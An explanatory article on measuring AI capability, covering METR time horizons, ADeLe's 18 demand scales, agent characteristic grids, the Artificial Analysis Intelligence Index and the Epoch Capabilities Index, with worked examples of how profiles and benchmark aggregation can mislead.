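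The doubling time is robust to errors in the human times, which the reanalysis varied while keeping the same tasks, but somewhat less robust to the choice of tasks. With the January 2026 suite, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in individual models' horizons mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and to a lesser extent to its new evaluation software.

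One new agent's measured horizon is weak evidence about the trend. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. She may well have been right, but the interval around METR's estimate extended down to 5.3 hours, and a true horizon that short would have meant almost no growth since the previous record.

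Extending the trend into the future adds uncertainty that better timing wouldn't remove. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four reasonable models of growth to METR's data. They describe the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. Forecasts that depend on the shape of the curve are uncertain for the same reason. METR gives the example of the AI Futures timelines model, in which changing one assumption about whether doublings speed up moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

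## Profiles over several kinds of difficulty

A time horizon places every task on one scale according to how long it takes people, from seconds to days. But a task may be hard because it requires rare knowledge, a long plan or very careful reading, and two agents can fail it for different reasons. Agents with the same difficulty profile can therefore be good at different things.

### The same profile with opposite strengths

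Suppose a suite has 80 tasks, each with a low or high demand on knowledge and a low or high demand on planning. An evaluator using a single difficulty scale calls a task easy if both demands are low, medium if one is high, and hard if both are high. Two agents attempt the suite: a "scholar" that knows a lot but plans badly, and a "planner" that plans well but knows little.

| Knowledge | Planning | Tasks | Level on one axis | Scholar | Planner |
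|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 20 | Easy | 95% | 95% |
| High | Low | 20 | Medium | 90% | 30% |
| Low | High | 20 | Medium | 30% | 90% |
| High | High | 20 | Hard | 20% | 20% |

Both agents have a profile of 95%, 60% and 20%, so they tie on capability, spread and every other number an evaluator could calculate from it. Measuring difficulty by how long tasks take people wouldn't distinguish the agents either if both kinds of medium task take an hour. Yet a company whose medium tasks all need planning would get a 30% success rate on them from the scholar and 90% from the planner.

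A second demand can also explain an odd profile. Agent A, from the original example, solves 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% of the tasks at the four difficulty levels, which makes it look erratic. Suppose that careful reading is needed for 30% of tasks at the easiest level and for 40%, 50% and 60% at the harder levels, and that A fails exactly those tasks. Anyone who knew which tasks needed careful reading could then predict all of A's results. Low generality on one axis may just mean that the evaluator chose the wrong axis.

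### Agent characteristic grids

*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) proposed the *agent characteristic grid*, an early way to show two task features at once. Each axis represents one feature. The colour of each cell shows the agent's success rate on tasks with that combination of features, and a number shows how many tasks there are.

They tried it on results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019 with tasks inspired by research on animal cognition. They used the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which an agent has to reach a reward in an open arena. They expected performance to depend on the reward's size, its distance and whether it was behind the agent, but not on its colour or whether it was on the left or right.

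Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates but different grids. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close. Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern by reward size or distance, but another grid showed that it did relatively well with rewards on its left and poorly with those on its right. Evaluators should therefore also check features that aren't supposed to matter.

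The study also had two problems that affect later methods. Rewards behind the agent tended to be further away, with a correlation of 0.66 between the two features, so their effects were hard to separate. Some distances also had no tasks. Burnell and colleagues calculate capability as the mean success rate over the cells that contain tasks, so that adding tasks to one cell doesn't give it more weight. However, the scholar and the planner tie again on this mean, at 58.75% each, so the full grid is more useful than its average.

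### How ADeLe rates tasks and measures abilities

Grids become impractical with many features. Eighteen demands with six levels each give $6^{18}$ combinations, or about 100 trillion. *ADeLe* (annotated demand levels) uses 18 separate curves instead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) describes the method.

The researchers first wrote a rubric for each of 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five are fields of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and its *volume*, the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. METR measures difficulty only by human time, which is one of these 18 scales.

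Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", and the rubric gives a description and three examples for each level. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 means elementary school, level 3 means high school, and level 5 means graduate study or beyond. A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o then applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions of 63 kinds from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

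Fifteen language models answered all the questions. To draw a model's curve for one demand, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level. For demand $d$ at level $l$, these are

$$Q_{d,l} = \{x : x_d = l \text{ and } x_j \leq l \text{ for every other demand } j\}$$

where $x_d$ is the rating of question $x$ on demand $d$. The model's success rate on these questions gives one point per level, and the researchers fit a logistic curve through the points. They also assume a success rate of zero at an imaginary level 20, which forces the curve to come down eventually.

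The model's *ability* is the level at which its curve crosses 50%. The researchers calculate it as the area under the curve, which is almost the same if the curve starts near 100%. For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions remain after the selection. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from 2024, answers 62% of them correctly and has an ability of 4.3. If an evaluator repeated each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

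### The other demands are only partly held down

The selection keeps other demands from exceeding the one being measured, but they can equal it. In the 80-task example, the selection for high knowledge would include the 20 tasks that also need a lot of planning. The scholar would score 55%, although it solves 90% of the tasks that are hard only because of the knowledge they require. If the suite had 60 tasks with both demands high, the scholar's score would drop to 37.5% even though the agent hadn't changed. An ability measured this way therefore depends on what else the questions at each level demand, though not on how many questions each level has.

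The ADeLe researchers acknowledge in the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the method depends on how demands are correlated in their set of questions. They considered keeping only questions with a single demand above zero, but such questions are so rare that this would have discarded most of the data.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a follow-up analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, raises the further problem that one ability can sometimes substitute for another. For example, a question might require reading several documents and doing some careful geometry to work out the distance between two villages, but an agent that already knows the distance can skip both steps. The question would still be rated as demanding in reading and mathematics under the rubrics, so the agent would get credit for both.

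### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which ones a model will get right. For each model, the ADeLe researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to make this prediction from the 18 demand levels and unguessability. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the question's full text.

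They also tested a single axis by asking GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a question the tested model answered correctly above one it got wrong. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | One difficulty rating | Word summary | Fine-tuned Llama |
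|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New kinds of task | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

ADeLe's advantage over the text-based predictors is largest on new benchmarks, where the word summary does no better than guessing. But the single difficulty rating also does well there. It scores slightly higher than the fine-tuned model and 0.05 lower than the 19 ratings, compared with 0.11 lower on familiar kinds of question. The stronger argument for ADeLe on new benchmarks is the accuracy of its probabilities, which are off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the single rating and 12 for the fine-tuned model.

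These results support the demand ratings more than the ability scores, because the forests never use the abilities. The researchers tested the abilities separately with a simple formula. It converts the gap between the model's ability and the question's level on each demand into a probability, then combines the probabilities, giving low ones extra influence. With the best setting they tried, the formula scored 0.76 over all the questions. That is respectable for a formula with almost nothing to train, but much closer to the single rating's 0.73 than to the forest's 0.84.

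### What benchmarks and models turned out to have

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. Under the ADeLe criteria, a benchmark's questions should cover a wide range of levels on the intended demand and have low levels on the others. Many benchmarks fail at least one of these tests. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score could have many causes. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time have such a narrow range of difficulty that a strong model's score would hardly change if the model improved.

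This helps explain some of the disagreement over whether language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scores near the top on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scores 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. One could use these scores to argue either side. OlymMATH's reasoning demands are mostly rated around level 3 in the easy half and level 4 in the hard half. The model's ability lies in that range, so its curve would predict a large drop.

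Difficulty ratings sometimes suggest a different explanation for low scores than the one a benchmark's paper gives. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one part that requires numerical answers and another that requires proofs. The RIMO paper attributes models' lower scores on the proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. But the proofs are rated much higher than the numerical problems for written expression, somewhat higher for comprehension, and only slightly higher for reasoning. The two parts are also graded by different methods.

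The same distilled model and Llama-3.1-405B are close to a real example of a planner and a scholar. They answered 69.8% and 68.3% of all the ADeLe questions correctly. Among the 15 models, very large ones had higher abilities on the knowledge scales than small distilled ones, while models trained to reason step by step did better on logic and quantities. The two models therefore probably have opposite strengths despite their nearly equal averages. All 15 models are now old, so these results are better evidence about the method than about current agents.

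### Time horizons in different fields

An evaluator without rubrics can still fit a separate profile for each field of work. METR did this in July 2025 with nine existing benchmarks and some data on Tesla's self-driving software. The best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were far shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months.

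Part of the gap in computer use may come from the need to click accurately, which people do without effort and which therefore hardly affects how long they take on a task. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR notes that poor clicking might not explain the short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

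The comparison between fields is rough, because most public leaderboards give only an overall percentage. For those, METR assumed that success falls with task length at the average slope from its own suite. If an agent solves 80% of a set of 30-minute tasks, METR's assumed slope of 0.6 per doubling in length gives a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. If the true slope were twice as steep, the horizon would be 67 minutes. An error of this size matters when comparing fields with similar horizons, but it is small next to a gap of 40 to 100 times.

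Even within software, tasks of the same length can differ in other ways. For example, METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Separate horizons for each field show where an agent is weak. To explain why, the evaluator would also need to know what the tasks in each field demand.

### The cost of more scales

ADeLe needs far more tasks than most agent benchmarks have. Only about 300 of its 16,108 questions measure how well a model understands other people's minds. If an evaluator spread METR's 228 tasks evenly over 18 scales with five levels each, each level of each scale would have two or three tasks. The ADeLe researchers removed most of the questions whose ratings were almost the same as those of many others, and found that the remaining 6,179 gave nearly the same ability estimates as the full set. That reduction is useful for questions that a model answers in one response, but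 6,179 would still be an enormous number of day-long software projects.

The other way to save is to use fewer scales. With only the six most informative scales as inputs, the forest's score falls from 0.84 to 0.81 on familiar kinds of question and hardly changes on new benchmarks. However, the most informative scales differ between model families, and the researchers warn that six chosen for one set of models and benchmarks may not suit another.

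Correlated demands are harder to deal with because an evaluator will struggle to tell which of the two abilities a model lacks. In ADeLe's questions, two pairs of demands have correlations above 0.8, and both pairs involve forming new concepts and abstractions. The researchers reply that questions can still be high on one demand and low on the other, and that the correlations come from the benchmarks they happened to choose. That is true, but the difficulty will remain until someone writes enough of those questions.

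The language model that rates the questions can also make mistakes. People judged that a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation needed no knowledge of applied science, but GPT-4o put it at level 4. GPT-4o might also rate questions as hard when it can't answer them itself, though two checks make a serious bias of that kind unlikely. When the researchers repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, they got almost the same predictive accuracy, and GPT-4o was still the easiest model to predict. GPT-4o's disagreements with people also had almost no overall correlation with its wrong answers. However, the two language models could still misjudge what a question demands in the same way.

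For current models, the most pressing problem is that the questions are too easy. No question is rated above 5, and *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which covers 21 models, finds that at least one model has passed level 5 on every group of scales. Scores above 5 depend heavily on the assumed curve, including the artificial zero at level 20. The ADeLe researchers propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, but it will need questions at those levels. The existing questions are also text-only and involve no tools, so they leave out much of what agents do.

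### When one axis is enough

One axis of difficulty is enough if the same tasks are hard for all the agents being compared, which is more likely when the tasks come from one field and the agents are built in similar ways. One axis is also often enough for a broad ranking, since a single shared factor explains most of the variation in scores across many benchmarks.

An evaluator can check this by splitting the tasks at one difficulty level by a suspected second demand. If one agent's lead is about the same in both halves, the second demand isn't needed for comparing those agents. The scholar and the planner tie on the medium tasks overall, but after the split each leads by 60 points in one half. Twenty tasks in each half would be enough to detect a difference that large, but detecting a 10-point difference would probably take hundreds.

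For an agent benchmark with a few hundred tasks, it makes sense to start with one difficulty axis and label one or two other demands that matter to the user, such as planning or screen use. A full set of 18 scales is worth the effort when the evaluator has thousands of short tasks or needs to predict how an agent will do on work that no existing benchmark covers.

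## Combining benchmarks of unequal difficulty into one index

Drawing a difficulty profile requires results for individual tasks, but for many agents the only public results are overall benchmark scores. Two agents have also often been tested on different benchmarks, partly because evaluators have little reason to run a benchmark on new agents once it saturates. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years.

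A plain average of the available results can rank a weaker model above a stronger one when the two took different tests. In Epoch AI's data for three mathematics benchmarks, GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice competition exam. Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model released a year later, scored 69% on the practice exam and 7% on FrontierMath. GPT-4o mini averages 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 averages 38%, although Claude leads by 62 points on the only test both took.

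Comparing agents only on shared benchmarks would fix this case. But an agent from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common, because any test the older one can partly solve is trivial for the newer one.

### Fixed weights and the same tests for everyone

The simple solution is to run the same tests on every model and give each test a fixed weight. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, does this in its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

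| Category | Evaluations and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

A benchmark's weight in the index has little to do with its number of tasks. CritPt and accuracy on AA-Omniscience each make up 10% of the index, but CritPt has 40 problems and AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions. Each CritPt problem is therefore worth 0.25% of the index, as much as accuracy on 75 AA-Omniscience questions. The rest of AA-Omniscience's weight is for how rarely the model gives false answers.

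AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of tasks from long business projects, produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Within those limits, a gain of 200 Elo points adds 1.5 points to the index. The company freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so models added later can't change it.

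This index is easy to check, and it has no missing scores to fill in. But it treats a gain from 10% to 20% on FrontierCode the same as a gain from 85% to 95%, and it needs new tests when the old ones saturate. Even small revisions can shift the scale, as when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade the answers in August and scores rose slightly. Claude Opus 5 led that version with 63, which isn't comparable with a score from version 5 because the set of evaluations has changed.

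### How overlapping results link benchmarks

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) doesn't require every model to take every test. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it uses 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

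$$\mu_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\beta_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as before, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\beta_b$ is its slope. $C_m$ is the model's ECI, which is its position on the same scale as $D_b$. Epoch AI calls this the model's capability, but it isn't the area under a difficulty profile. The formula is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task. A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty therefore has an expected score of 50% on that benchmark.

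Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 1. One model takes both and scores 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. On the formula's scale, the model is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. A second model takes only the old benchmark, a third takes only the new one, and both score 50%. The third model is therefore 3 units ahead of the second, and the second should score about 5% on the new benchmark.

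Real benchmarks have different slopes, so one shared model isn't enough to link them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and dropped models with three or fewer results. They then estimated the positions, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores.

The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, as on other IRT scales, and so is its unit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

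That makes the scale purely relative, so no ECI value by itself shows that a model is good enough for a job. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November 2026, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees when it tested them on real tasks from its work.

### The same gain on two benchmarks

Epoch AI illustrates the role of a benchmark's slope with WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. The first two rows below use Epoch AI's expected scores, and the last two follow from the formula.

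| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% | 32% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 66% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% | 86% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% | 94% |

Each row is 10 ECI points above the last, but the plain average rises by about 34 points, then 20, then 8. A chart of the average would show a large jump followed by a slowdown, although progress on the ECI scale was steady.

The average gain also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Going from 140 to 150 adds 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The average gain would be about 27 points for a suite with three benchmarks like WeirdML and one like ARC-AGI, and about 40 for the reverse mix.

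A benchmark is likely to be steep if most of its tasks are about equally hard. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but saturates sooner.

In theory, a 10-point gain on the index is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. This assumes the logistic curve is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well. The data therefore don't determine the curve's exact shape, and a different shape would space the models somewhat differently.

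### The Bayesian version

In November 2026, Epoch AI announced a change to how it fits the index. The earlier method looked for the single best set of positions, difficulties and slopes. The new *Bayesian* method draws many plausible sets, with more draws where the fit is better. A model's published ECI is its average over these draws, and its 90% *credible interval* runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two models, an evaluator can count the draws in which each one ranks higher.

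The fit also needs an assumption about how far scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu_{m,b}(1-\mu_{m,b})}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is a noise level estimated separately for each benchmark. If it is 5 percentage points, the standard deviation is 5 points at an expected score of 50%, 3 points at 90% and 1 point at 99%. The beta distribution can't produce exact zeros or ones, so Epoch AI first changes any score below 0.001 or above 0.999 to the nearer limit.

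A model needs at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. The index also includes a qualifying model's scores outside that range. The rule makes sense because a score of 99% shows that a model is well above a benchmark's level but gives little information about how far above.

The intervals can still be wide. Epoch AI's table of frontier models gives o1-mini an ECI of 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Since late 2024 the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year, so this 5-point interval covers about four months of progress.

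The intervals also don't cover every source of variation. In the same table, o3 scores 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, but it scores about 144 in another fit that Epoch AI published. The difference could come from different data or a different method. An ECI value should therefore include a date, and comparisons between models should use values from the same fit.

A model name on the index can also stand for several agents, because Ho and colleagues took many scores from outside sources that used different harnesses. When a model had several results, they kept the best one. They left out harnesses built for one benchmark, because a system with results on only one test can't help link that test to others.

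### Does one number describe a model?

The index assumes that a stronger model is stronger on every benchmark. Benchmark results broadly support this. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 within the same category and 0.68 across categories. However, the data cover models released years apart, which makes these correlations higher than they would be among current leading models.

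A stricter test is to predict each score from the model's ECI and look at the errors. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. Some of the remaining errors were systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

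Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component gives positive weight to all the main benchmarks and accounts for about half the variation. The second gives positive weight to computer use and other agentic tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

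The second component is only borderline significant. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look more orderly than it is, since the estimates follow patterns already in the table. However, the prediction errors show a similar pattern, which is further evidence for a coding-heavy Claude profile.

Even a dominant first component wouldn't prove that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI points out that developers might be working on each skill separately, but improving them all at once because customers want them all. That would produce much the same scores. The difference matters for a specialised model, because its results on a few benchmarks would be poor evidence about its skill elsewhere. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

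One remedy is to calculate a separate index for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates each model's capability using only mathematics or only software benchmarks. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with an overall ECI of 160.

With this method, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude models are above their general ECI in software and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it is less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The method can compare fields for one model at a time, but it can't show that software skills are improving faster than mathematical ones, because Epoch AI scales every field's index to rise at the same overall pace.

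A more ambitious remedy fits several abilities at once. A summer 2026 version of the index has four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a model's expected score depends on the weighted sum of its abilities, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The axes come from the pattern of results, unlike ADeLe's scales, which come from rubrics.

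The four-axis version predicts held-out scores much better than a single-axis one. Some of the improvement probably comes from including people as test-takers. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and graduate science questions very hard, while for many models the reverse is true. No single ordering of difficulty can fit both, so the improvement is weaker evidence about differences between models.

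Fitting the extra axes also requires more data than exists. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family tend to improve. No frontier model had been tested on the benchmarks that best define the question-answering axis, so the positions of frontier models on that axis came from the assumptions. For now, one axis plus a few field-specific indices seems a better compromise for most readers.

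### What the index would do with A and B

Separate fields don't help with agents A and B, which differ in how much their scores drop as tasks get harder. If all 100 of their tasks form one benchmark, both agents score 60% and get the same position. If the four difficulty levels are separate benchmarks, A scores 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, and B scores 95%, 60%, 20% and 0%. The index would then include A, which has four scores between 10% and 90%, but leave out B, which has only two.

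Suppose the evaluator includes B anyway. The four benchmarks have difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on an unscaled version of the index, already estimated from other agents' results, and each has a slope of 1. The evaluator then chooses each agent's position to minimise the squared errors in its scores. Epoch AI does the same for its field-specific indices, but adds a small penalty on extreme values.

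| Benchmarks used | A's position | B's position |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and moderate | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| Hard and very hard | 0.77 | −1.10 |
| All four | 0.33 | −0.28 |

B ranks higher on the easier pair and A ranks higher on the harder pair. With all four benchmarks, A is ahead, partly because the very hard one now counts as a full benchmark despite having only ten tasks. The fitted position also describes A badly, since it implies scores of 86% on the easy benchmark and 24% on the very hard one, but A scored 70% and 40%.

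The index is meant to make results from different benchmarks comparable. This works if every agent's success falls with difficulty in roughly the way the benchmark curves predict. It fails for A, whose index is more than one unit higher if it takes the two harder tests instead of the two easier ones.

Dividing a benchmark can change the index even if the parts are equally difficult. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves gives the same questions about twice the weight. They used overall scores because many benchmarks lack published question-level results, and they suggest fitting the model to individual questions where possible.

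Missing results cause the same kind of problem when developers choose what to publish. A company with a model like A could publish only its results on the harder tests. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of selective reporting or training for the test by comparing models' positions on nine benchmarks that leading developers report and ten that they don't. Positions were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the gap isn't clear evidence of gaming. But with so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

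An evaluator who suspects two agents have crossing profiles can fit each agent's position separately on the easier and harder benchmarks, as in the table. If an agent's two positions differ by much more than their uncertainty, its single index value is a poor guide to its performance on either set.

### When an agent outgrows the benchmarks

As with single tasks, results near 50% give the most information about an agent. As its expected score approaches 100%, the scatter shrinks but the curve flattens faster. If the benchmark's difficulty and slope are known, the uncertainty in an agent's position from one score is approximately

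$$\frac{2\sigma_b}{\beta_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a noise level of 5 percentage points, that is about 1 ECI point at a score of 50%, 1.6 at 90% and 4.8 at 99%.

A shallow benchmark stays useful for longer as models improve. Suppose WeirdML has the same noise level as ARC-AGI. For a model at their shared difficulty of 145.4, the uncertainty is about 1 point with ARC-AGI and 2.5 points with WeirdML. For a model 20 points higher, it is about 4 points with ARC-AGI and 3.3 with WeirdML.

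Faulty questions make high scores even less informative. If the answer key were wrong for 5% of a benchmark's questions, a perfect agent would score about 95%. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, the formula would convert this to an ECI of about 159, however capable the agent was.

Even a large collection of benchmarks can be too easy to measure a leading model precisely. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's internal version of the index has hundreds of benchmarks, but most are below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score more uncertain. Adding a benchmark near the model's level would reduce this uncertainty far more than adding more old ones, because the model would fail enough of it to show where its limits are.

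A new benchmark's difficulty is uncertain at first. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since nearly all models score close to zero on them. If the estimate is 5 points too high, a model that scores 50% on the benchmark gets 5 points too much credit from that result. The error should shrink as more models get mid-range scores. Benchmark designers should therefore release harder tests before the old ones saturate, so that some models get mid-range scores on both.
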